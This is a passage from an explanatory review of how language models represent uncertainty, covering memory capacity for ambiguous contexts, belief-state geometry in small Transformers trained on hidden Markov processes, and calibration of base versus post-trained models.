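Their estimate of storage capacity comes from a simple memory. For each context, add a copy of its hidden state to the rows of the $k$ tokens that can follow it. To recall the context, multiply the matrix by its hidden state. The right rows return a score of 1, plus interference from the other contexts stored in them. If the matrix stores $n$ contexts, each row holds about $nk/d$ of them. The squared overlap between two random directions averages $1/h$, so the interference has a variance of about

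$$\frac{nk}{hd}.$$

Recall works while this variance stays small, so $n$ can grow in proportion to $hd/k$. A counting argument shows that no other way of filling the matrix allows a much larger $n$, because $hd$ adjustable numbers can produce only a limited number of different sets of lists.

A context with ten continuations therefore takes about ten times as much capacity as a context with one, because the matrix has ten associations to store. Trained matrices did somewhat better than the formula suggests. With $h$ and $d$ both at 128, they stored 1,028 contexts at $k = 4$ and 385 at $k = 16$, so four times as many continuations cut the number of contexts stored by a factor of 2.7. Based on the trend across all the values tested, going from $k = 1$ to $k = 10$ would cut it by a factor of about 6.

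Ambiguity also slows learning. Each of $k$ equally likely tokens is the actual next token only $1/k$ of the time, so the gap between the scores of right and wrong tokens at first grows at a rate of $1/k$. Let $t$ be training time, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. For a single context, the divergence from the true distribution is approximately

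$$\log\frac{d}{k} - \frac{t}{k} \;\text{ early on, and }\; \frac{k}{t} \;\text{ late in training.}$$

Both formulas assume that $k$ is much smaller than $d$ and that the matrix is far from full, so that there is enough space for all the contexts.

These formulas also assume that the model trains on the whole true distribution. In practice, each training step uses one sampled token, raising its score and lowering the others. The samples vary only when more than one continuation is possible. This variation pushes the scores of equally likely tokens apart, while the loss pulls them back together. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the two effects balance when the remaining divergence averages $\eta(k-1)/(4k)$. Lowering the learning rate during training, as developers usually do, should reduce this error.

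The table compares predictions with one possible next token and with ten, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The divergences are calculated with the exact equation, not the two approximations to it.

| | $k = 1$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts stored, relative to $k = 1$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Width needed for exact representation | 2 | 20 |
| Divergence before training | 10.82 | 8.52 |
| Divergence at $t = 5$ | 5.83 | 8.02 |
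| Divergence at $t = 1{,}000$ | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Leftover error from sampling, $\eta = 0.1$ | 0 | 0.0225 |

The ambiguous context starts with a lower divergence, because a uniform guess is less wrong about it, but its divergence is soon higher than the predictable context's. Part of this difference would arise for any learner. Someone who tallied next tokens would see the predictable context's only continuation after one observation, but would need about 29 observations on average to see all ten continuations of the ambiguous one.

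The assumption that matters most for uncertainty is that every context has its own random list of continuations. In real text, many contexts share a list. A model that hasn't learned a stranger's birthday can spread its probability over the calendar and use the same spread for every stranger, so it doesn't have to store 365 dates per person. Zucchet and colleagues accept that shared structure of this kind can make even rare contexts easy to predict. Their result describes the capacity needed to memorise many unrelated distributions, which is much greater than the capacity needed for one distribution that many contexts share.

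### Tests on Transformers

To test the theory on whole networks, Zucchet and colleagues generated text in which each word depended only on the two before it. They took the frequencies from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and kept the 2,000 most common words. This gave about 1.1 million two-word contexts with known true next-word distributions. The main model was a four-layer Transformer with 4 million parameters, trained on about 100 million words.

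Real distributions are rarely uniform, so the researchers measured ambiguity by effective support size, which is $e$ raised to the power of the entropy. It gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. The earlier example about Australia's capital, with an entropy of 0.38, has an effective support size of about 1.5.

The model made larger errors on more ambiguous contexts than on less ambiguous ones that were equally common in training. Adding parameters or training steps helped at every level of ambiguity. Widening the last hidden state, or training on full distributions instead of sampled words, helped mainly with ambiguous contexts, as the theory predicts. The predicted slow start didn't appear, presumably because even the shortest run had passed that phase.

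The model also consistently gave too much probability to words that could not come next, so its predictions had more entropy than the true distributions. A network that kept only the most likely continuation would have produced predictions with too little entropy.

Because nobody knows the true next-token distributions of natural text, Zucchet and colleagues used the base version of OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version diverged from it on 100,000 passages. They estimated how common each context was by counting other contexts with similar hidden states. Among equally common contexts, the small model again diverged more on the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity explained up to 37% of the variation in the logarithm of the divergence, or up to 68% when ambiguity was measured more crudely, by counting every token above a small probability threshold.

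This evidence is weaker than the synthetic test because the larger model presumably has trouble with ambiguous contexts too, and the frequency estimate is unreliable for rare ones. As an exception, the two models made very similar predictions in some contexts that seemed rare. Many of these exceptions involved copying. In 61% of them, the last token had already appeared in the passage, followed by the same continuation, compared with 11% elsewhere.

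Izzo's study supports the finding by comparing Pythia's predictions with counts from Pythia's own training text, rather than using one model to judge another. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model's error rose with the entropy of the counts (rank correlation 0.81). One such context was a line of program code that stops just before a variable name. It occurred 14,151 times, and the names that followed were about as varied as 311 equally likely tokens. The model's prediction was as spread out as about 1,000 equally likely tokens, and 79% of its probability would have had to move to match the counts. Among these frequent, high-entropy contexts, longer ones had smaller errors. Pythia's developers set this model's starting parameters incorrectly, which may have made its errors larger.

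Both studies suggest that a prediction's high entropy can come partly from real variety in the text and partly from poor learning, and that more capacity or training could remove the part that comes from poor learning.

### Strong and weak patterns in text

Rarity also makes a pattern hard to learn, even when the next token is certain. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, capture both rarity and ambiguity in a table of how likely each continuation is after each context, weighted by how often the context occurs. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simple patterns, called modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations and has a strength, called its singular value.

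In the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another links various opening brackets to the closing bracket. At the other extreme, a mode may consist of one context and one continuation that occur only together. If that context has probability $q$, the mode has strength $\sqrt{q}$, so a pairing with a probability of one in a million has a strength of 0.001. If the context instead has $k$ equally likely continuations that follow no other context, the strength is $\sqrt{q/k}$, so the strength with ten continuations is about a third of the strength with one.

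Chen and Murfet define the effective true distribution by dropping every mode below a chosen strength and then taking the nearest valid set of probabilities. They compare it with the original data using the local learning coefficient, a standard measure of model complexity. It measures how quickly the region of parameter settings with nearly the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. Researchers estimate it by letting the parameters move randomly around their trained values and recording how much the loss rises. Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain conditions, the estimate is almost the same whether or not the weak modes are dropped.

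One of those conditions is that the model's probabilities, and the directions in which training would push its parameters, already respond very little to the weak modes. The theorem therefore shows that this complexity measure would miss weak modes in a model that responds this little to them, not that Transformers ignore them. The proof also requires a fairly smooth loss. For settings used with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curvature of the loss would have to stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no published figure for large Transformers, and a small image network had an estimated curvature of 150. They also suggest that raising the inverse temperature, which makes the random wandering favour low-loss parameters more strongly, would make the estimate sensitive to weaker modes.

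Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, ask which patterns a network keeps when it can't keep them all. In their simplified setting, a network of width $N$ learns several prediction tasks, each made up of features of different importance. They prove that the best such network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, meaning the frequency of the task multiplied by the importance of the feature. Suppose one task makes up 85% of the data and another 15%, and each has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on:

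| Feature | Utility | Width at which the network keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.850 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.213 | 2 |
| Rare task, first | 0.150 | 3 |
| Common task, third | 0.094 | 4 |

A network of width 1 keeps only the dominant pattern. By width 3, the network keeps the main feature of the rare task instead of a minor feature of the common one.

The same study added new tasks, at controlled frequencies, to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference. In a small network, updates from common tasks overwrite what the network learned from the last rare example before the next one arrives. A larger network has already fitted the common tasks well, so those updates are weak and what it learns from rare examples can build up.

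### Learning from contexts that occur once

Long contexts almost never repeat, so each usually has only one next token in the training text, with an observed frequency of 100%. A model that minimized its training loss would give that token all the probability, and so would show no uncertainty on any text it had seen.

Large models usually stop well short of this. In Izzo's data, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once, yet the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's prediction for the next token is about as spread out as a uniform choice among 470 tokens. The model has to combine what it has learned from similar contexts to arrive at a sensible spread.

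*Beyond Co-occurence* studies how such similarities arise, using inputs that share hidden attributes but each have a different correct label, so the labels don't show which inputs are alike. Early in training, the network's representations still cluster by shared attribute. With enough capacity and time, the clusters dissolve until the representations of all inputs are equally far apart. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, find a similar order in next-token training. Models encode concepts that match the modes of a table recording which words follow which contexts, and they learn the most important concepts first.

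If large language models stay in something like the early phase, because they see most of their text only a few times and can't memorise all of it, limited capacity helps to produce graded uncertainty. This is a conjecture, since the clustering result comes from a controlled task, but it counts against the sceptic's view of compression as purely a loss. A network with unlimited capacity and training time could memorise each observed continuation separately and be certain of all of them.

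### "A single dominant structure"

A Transformer can keep more than one structure. An output matrix of width $h$ can combine up to $h$ independent patterns, and small Transformers trained on data with known hidden states can represent several hidden factors at once. The evidence supports only the claim that limited width, parameters and training time favour patterns that are frequent and unambiguous.

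This bias affects uncertainty and provenance differently. A distribution over many continuations takes a lot of capacity to store if it is peculiar to one context, but little if thousands of contexts share it, as with unknown birthdays. The link between a claim and the one document that contains it is usually unambiguous, so it also takes little capacity. The link may be hard to learn because it is rare, but repeating it in the training text or using a larger model can overcome this.

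## Small Transformers trained on data with known hidden states

A Transformer may be able to make graded predictions even if its hidden states don't distinguish ignorance from chance. Researchers test whether they do by training small Transformers on artificial sequences, because nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text. With artificial sequences, they can calculate the ideal uncertainty and look for it inside the model. These experiments are the strongest evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of uncertainty without any explicit structure for it.

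### Updating a belief by hand

The sequences come from a hidden Markov process, which has a fixed set of internal conditions. At each step, it emits a token and either changes condition or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current condition. (Researchers usually call the conditions "hidden states", but that term also refers to the vectors inside a Transformer.) An observer sees only the tokens. The observer's **belief state** is the probability of each condition, given the tokens so far.

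If the earlier coin with an unknown 90/10 bias was chosen at random from a heads-biased coin and a tails-biased one, each starts with a probability of 0.5. After the first flip lands heads, multiplying each coin's probability by its chance of landing heads gives 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing by their total, 0.50, gives a belief of 0.90 in the heads-biased coin and 0.10 in the tails-biased one. If the second flip lands tails, the products are 0.90 × 0.10 and 0.10 × 0.90. These are equal, so the belief returns to 0.5 for each coin.

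Only the numbers of heads and tails matter here, but their order would matter too if the condition could change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone swaps the coins after each flip. The probability that the heads-biased coin is now in use is then 0.37 after heads then tails, but 0.63 after tails then heads. The older flip counts for less because it may have come from the other coin.

The general rule combines both steps. Write the belief as a row of probabilities $\eta$, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in condition $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to condition $j$. After the observer sees $x$, the new belief is

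$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\text{sum of the entries of } \eta\, T^{(x)}}.$$

Different belief states can give the same next-token prediction, as with the two detective stories. In an example from *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, a process repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit", and the observer starts at an unknown point. The table shows the probability of each position and how much of the total uncertainty about the next token is epistemic. That total is 0.693 in every row.

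| Tokens so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance of a 1 | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 0.462 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

The correct prediction is 50% in all three rows. After "1, 0" the next token is already determined but the observer doesn't know which it is, while after "0, 1" the next token is random. A model whose hidden states contain the belief state therefore has the information to distinguish ignorance from chance, even when its next-token probabilities are identical.

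### Recovering beliefs from a Transformer

For the same paper, Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained Transformers with four layers and hidden states of 64 numbers. They used sequences of up to ten tokens and trained the models only to predict the next token.

The first process, Mess3, has three conditions and three tokens. At each step it has a 90% chance of staying in its condition and a 5% chance of moving to each of the others. It then emits the current condition's favoured token 85% of the time and each other token 7.5% of the time. A belief about the three conditions can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one condition. The beliefs that Mess3 sequences can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

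The researchers calculated the ideal belief after each sequence and used linear regression to predict it from the model's last hidden state. The regression could only take weighted sums of the 64 numbers, so it couldn't do the belief update itself. It reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02. The pattern also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The error fell during training, so the untrained network did not already contain the pattern.

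Each belief state in Mess3 has a different next-token prediction, so the model's hidden states might contain only that prediction. The second process, RRXOR, tests this possibility because many of its 36 possible belief states share a next-token prediction. RRXOR repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match.

The model represented these beliefs differently. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the beliefs recovered from the model, whereas distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%. However, the regression failed on each layer alone, including the last, and succeeded only when the researchers joined the hidden states from all the layers. Joining them gives the regression more numbers to fit, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than the evidence from Mess3. The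 failure on the last layer also means that the hidden state closest to the output can lose a distinction that the model as a whole contains.

The theory does not require a Transformer to store beliefs in a linearly readable form. One hand-built Transformer solves RRXOR perfectly, although linear regression cannot recover its beliefs. The finding that training produces linearly readable beliefs therefore comes from experiments.

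Further training improves the beliefs up to a point. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 copies of a similar Mess3 model for ten times as many steps as the original study. The regression error fell steadily along with the prediction loss. In one run of 100 times the original length, the error eventually rose again and began to level off short of the ideal. A finite Transformer can't calculate the exact beliefs, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that this one was settling on a nearby approximation that it could.

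The approximation's output can still be very accurate. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a model with 2.68 million parameters predicted tokens from a hidden Markov process. On sequences no longer than those it was trained on, the entropy of its predictions differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. The entropy rose when recent tokens left the hidden state ambiguous and fell when they clearly identified it.

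### How attention approximates a sequential update

Each belief update takes in one token and depends on the previous belief. Within a layer, attention processes all positions in parallel and keeps no running memory. A progress report from Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, describes these two processes as in deep tension.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer Transformers trained on Mess3 get around this. They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each token. If $S_d$ is the condition at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$, the sum is

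$$\Pr(S_d) + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \Pr(S_d)\big].$$

Each token's correction is the change in belief that the token would justify if the observer had seen no others. The corrections don't depend on one another, so attention can calculate them in parallel.

For example, suppose each condition emits its favoured token 60% of the time and the process stays in its current condition 70% of the time. Before any token arrives, condition A has a probability of 0.333. Seeing its favoured token, A, raises this to 0.600, a correction of 0.267. An A one step further back contributes 0.55 times as much, or 0.147, because the process may have moved since then. Each further step back multiplies the correction by another 0.55.

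| Sequence | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief in condition A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.747 | 0.735 |
| A, A, A | 0.827 | 0.788 |
| A long run of A's | 0.926 | 0.818 |

The sum becomes overconfident because it counts each A as new evidence, even though a repeated A is less surprising than the first. After attention produces the sum, the feed-forward network at each position adjusts it to closely approximate the exact belief.

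The trained models matched this account. The attention weight on an earlier token depended almost entirely on how far back it was, and shrank with distance at the predicted rate. The vector that attention copied from each position pointed towards the corner of the triangle for that position's token.

The account also predicted when a single attention head would fail. If Mess3 leaves its condition more than two-thirds of the time, an A makes condition A less likely one step later but more likely two steps later. The corrections then have to alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head learned incomplete beliefs and made worse predictions. Adding a second head, which could supply the negative corrections, fixed the problem.

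Adding up one-token corrections can't explain every result. In RRXOR, no single token gives any information about a later one, so a model has to combine two bits to predict the third. Piotrowski and colleagues accept that models with more layers, trained on more complicated data, will need a broader explanation.

### Keeping several uncertainties apart

Text involves many uncertainties at once, such as the topic, the writer's mood and who "she" refers to. A model could track every combination of possibilities together or track each uncertainty separately. Five independent processes with three conditions each have $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Tracking them together takes 242 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. Tracking them separately takes only two numbers per process, or ten in all.

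In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which code a Transformer learns. They ran five processes in parallel, three Mess3 and two of another type, and merged their outputs into a single token at each step. This gave a vocabulary of 433 tokens, including a start marker. The model received only an arbitrary ID number for each token, with no sign that the token had five parts.

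The model nevertheless learned the separate code. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its hidden states, compared with about 135 for a joint code. The beliefs about different processes lay in nearly perpendicular directions, so changing one would barely affect the others. Models with hidden states of 480 numbers, more than enough for the joint code, gave similar results.

The researchers then made the separate code inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell genuine tokens, which give evidence about all five processes, from random ones, which give none. This links the uncertainties about the processes, and a separate code loses those links. The models still came to use roughly ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With 20% random tokens they stayed close to the separate code, and with more noise they gradually expanded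 beyond it.

Next-token training can therefore lead a model to represent several uncertainties separately without a designer assigning a place to each. But because the model tends to use separate codes, it may represent how uncertain it is about two things without representing that they depend on each other. The experiment does not repeat the RRXOR test, because in these processes each belief corresponds to exactly one prediction of that process's next output.

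### Tracking which source produced a text

The two coins also illustrate data from several sources. Each sequence uses one coin, chosen before it begins, just as a web page is either a forum thread or an instruction manual throughout. A reader has to work out both the kind of source and what is happening within it.

In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) trained a four-layer Transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3 with different settings. Each sequence came entirely from one version. Both versions used the same three tokens, so no single token showed which version it came from.

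The ideal belief assigns a probability to each of six conditions, three for each source. Each is the probability of the source multiplied by the probability of the condition within that source. If the first source has a probability of 0.8 and the belief within it is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its three conditions have probabilities of 0.56, 0.16 and 0.08. As evidence against a source builds up, the probabilities of all its conditions shrink towards zero.

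Linear regression recovered these beliefs from the trained model with an $R^2$ of about 0.985 on new sequences, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same procedure scored about 0.45 on an untrained network. Even random weights preserve some information about recent tokens, so a moderate $R^2$ alone would have been poor evidence of learning. The beliefs vary in five dimensions and the next-token probabilities in only two, so the hidden states contained much more information than the next-token probabilities.

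This is a limited form of provenance. The model tracks what kind of source produced the text in its context, which affects every later token. Identifying the training document it learned a fact from is much harder, with or without source labels in the training text.

### From artificial sequences to language models

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought the method closer to natural language. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents and, at each token, added one of eight vectors to its hidden states, which slightly changed its choice of words. The vectors formed a ring. From one token to the next, Jerpelea kept the same vector 95% of the time and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours.

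Jerpelea then trained a new Transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone. A regression on its hidden states identified the active vector 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the writing model. The regression predicted the ideal observer's full belief with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

A second Transformer helps show how much of this fit depends on learning the ring. Its training documents used the same eight vectors, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven. It still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring documents. The two models performed equally well before the first switch in each document, where having learned the ring could not help. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current style of writing, and only a little from having learned which style was likely to follow.

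This weaker result is understandable, because each token carried only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about the active vector (the result of a fair coin flip carries 0.693), and the model also had to learn the rest of the language. The result suggests that models trained on real text may form rough beliefs about minor hidden conditions.

Existing language models have a harder task with an unfamiliar artificial process, because they must learn its rules from the prompt. According to *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 needs roughly 100 samples to infer the average and spread of a list of random numbers. When the source of the numbers changes, the model's predictions quickly shift to the new average but become more spread out, returning to the correct spread after about 300 tokens.

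*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on sequences from 75 hidden Markov processes. Without further training, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences grew longer. For a process with three conditions, linear regression using Qwen-3-1.7B's activations recovered the ideal observer's beliefs almost perfectly from the second layer onwards.

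Dai and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. They ran it on one sequence, replaced the hidden state at the latest position with the one from another sequence, and checked whether the prediction changed to suit the other sequence. In the later layers it did, even when they replaced only the part of the hidden state that the regression used. For a slow-changing process with noisy tokens, replacing the entire hidden state in the first three layers failed to redirect the prediction, although the regression could already recover the belief there. Later layers can still attend to earlier positions, which the replacement leaves unchanged. Another model, OLMo-2-1B, predicted the sequences less well. Its beliefs were also easy to recover, but the replacements failed completely.

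The models appeared to use a simpler method than the exact sequential update, learning from the prompt how the last few tokens predict the next one. This method fitted their behaviour and the replacement tests better. A small Transformer that Dai and colleagues trained on a single process also relied mainly on recent tokens, and its output weights almost matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens.

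The regressions are harder to interpret because a summary of recent tokens can closely resemble a belief state. Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026) prove in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* that for processes in which old evidence fades, the error from using only the most recent tokens shrinks exponentially as the window grows. A good fit to the ideal beliefs therefore shows that a model has the relevant information, but not that it reached those beliefs by exact updating. That information is what matters for detecting uncertainty, but a method based on a short window will fail when the decisive clue came much earlier.

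### Uncertain contexts and missing facts

Predicting a hidden Markov process involves learning how the process works and inferring its current hidden state from the context. The original Mess3 model had 64 million training sequences to learn the process from. The regressions then tested how well it inferred the hidden state.

A language model that doesn't know a fact, such as the year the obscure bridge opened, has failed at the first task. An ideal observer would already know the year that writers give, so the ideal belief state contains no uncertainty about it. In these experiments, such ignorance would appear only as an error in the regression, and we can't tell from the regression whether the model represents its own error.

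Transformers might handle both kinds of uncertainty similarly. If a model hasn't learned a stranger's birthday, it could treat the date as a hidden condition of the document, which a later sentence may reveal. But it would first have to tell whose birthdays it has learned. The artificial processes contain nothing equivalent, so evidence for that ability has to come from large language models, including from probes for factual correctness.

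## Calibration measurements in large language models

Researchers can check whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, even for real-world questions, where they can't calculate ideal beliefs as they can for artificial processes. These tests commonly measure confidence as the probability of an answer token, the share of sampled answers that agree, or a number the model writes when asked. A model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly calibrated by another.

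### Multiple-choice questions

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. Their prompts listed the possible answers with letters, so that each answer took one token and different wordings could not split its probability. They sorted the predictions by probability into ten groups of equal size and compared each group's average probability with its share of correct answers. The average gap is the **expected calibration error**. On almost every test, larger models had smaller calibration errors, and a few solved examples in the prompt reduced the errors further. Large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

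Calibration also improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

A model can choose among listed answers just by comparing them. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above", which is right only when all the other options are wrong. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model was biased against the new option, and 20 solved examples did not help. When the prompt instead proposed a single answer and asked whether it was true or false, the same model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. The problem may therefore come more from the phrase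 "none of the above" than from judging answers one at a time.

Models can also judge their own answers in the true/false format. Without solved examples, the probability of "True" usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and on short-answer tasks it improved further when the prompt showed several of the model's other attempts at the same question. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

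Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell from a question alone if it will answer correctly. They added an output that estimates the probability of a correct answer, and trained it on trivia questions, sampling 30 of the model's answers to each. On new trivia questions, the output separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same output scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage, where it gave low probabilities to almost everything. Training on all these tasks raised the last-word score to 0.85. Two models of similar ability but different training text were each somewhat better at predicting their own successes than the other's, which suggests that the output learned more than which questions are hard for any model.

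### How post-training changes the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature, a number that divides every score before softmax, to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, this change would lower the probability of "Canberra" from 0.89 to 0.63 and raise that of "Sydney" from 0.10 to 0.26. Since this single adjustment fixed most of the problem, post-training had mainly exaggerated the models' confidence, and they could still distinguish likely from unlikely answers. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature cannot fix.

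OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training also worsened calibration in a much more capable model. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often each was right, but the post-trained model's did not. The two versions had about the same average accuracy on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI gave them, so post-training had not simply removed knowledge.

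Rewards can have this effect because they may not favour accurate probabilities. A model that earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one scores the most points on average by always giving its most likely answer, just as the faulty loss described earlier favours a forecast of 100%.

More recent open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. When both versions were given the same plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy on MMLU by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.19. Adding the chat template, the special markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, raised the error further to 0.22, so most of the increase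 came from post-training rather than the chat format.

### Measuring confidence by meaning

Most real questions don't come with lettered options, and a model can word the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Apple researchers Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured models' confidence in an answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. For each question, they gave a model five solved examples and sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. For mathematics, they usually extracted the final number or expression from each answer. For other questions, a second language model reduced each answer to its core and grouped those with the same meaning.

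The largest group is the model's prediction, and its share of the 50 samples is the model's confidence. Suppose 35 answers to a question about the capital of France mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin. The model then predicts Paris with 70% confidence. The model has **semantic calibration** if its predictions with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

Next-token training never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why it should produce this result. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by showing that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss. For example, if a model is right on only 60% of the questions on which it has 70% confidence, it could do so by making all the wordings of its top answer slightly less likely on those questions.

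To make this precise, let $c$ be the model's confidence and $a$ its accuracy on questions with that confidence. A re-weighting multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number $\tau$ may depend on $c$ but on nothing else about the question. The average loss changes by

$$\log\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau.$$

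The first term comes from the rescaling, and the second from the correct answers that fall in the largest group. At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this expression is $c - a$. An overconfident model can therefore lower its loss with a slightly negative $\tau$, and an underconfident one with a slightly positive $\tau$. When $c = a$ the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards, no other value of $\tau$ does better. Applying this at every level of confidence proves the theorem that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such re-weighting lowers its loss. For the model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy, the best re-weighting lowers its confidence to 60% and reduces its loss by 0.023 per question.

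### The conjectured steps

The theorem shows that two properties always occur together, but not that training produces either of them. Nakkiran and colleagues fill this gap with a conjecture about base models. They assume that if a model could easily learn a re-weighting that lowers its loss, it will already have learned it during next-token training. Earlier work proved a related result about which functions slightly larger networks can represent, but nobody has proved the assumption for large language models.

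They then ask when a re-weighting is easy to learn. To make "Paris" answers less likely, a model has to start adjusting at the first token, which may be only "The" or "It's". The right adjustment multiplies the probability of each possible next token by

$$1 - g + g\,e^{\tau},$$

where $g$ is the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the largest group. A model that can estimate $g$ needs only a small extra calculation to make the change. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this, which shows that the change is easy to represent but not that training would find it.

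Together, these steps predict that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can determine, before it starts writing, how its answers would divide among possible meanings. It does not need to identify which meaning is correct. The argument also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues think web text is broad enough for models to behave as if they had been trained on ordinary trivia and school mathematics.

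The same reasoning may explain why some image classifiers are badly overconfident. Their developers often keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise, as long as accuracy improves. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

### What the experiments found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models answered mathematics problems from GSM8K (primary-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They answered in a few words or a full sentence, and on the mathematics problems also after step-by-step reasoning.

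When base models answered directly, nearly all were well calibrated on all four datasets. Answering in full sentences made little difference, even though it gave the models many more ways to word an answer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even models with fewer than a billion parameters generally did well. This differs from multiple-choice tests, where calibration improves with size. Small models may be worse at matching an answer to its letter, which open questions don't require.

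Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To find out which part of post-training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second had also been trained on example conversations, using the same cross-entropy loss as next-token training. The third had both that training and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the third was much worse.

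This comparison suggests that moving away from cross-entropy training harms calibration more than learning to follow instructions does, though it involves only one family of models. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Nakkiran and colleagues write less specifically that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration. The Mistral comparison better supports the 2025 abstract, in which they blamed reinforcement learning.

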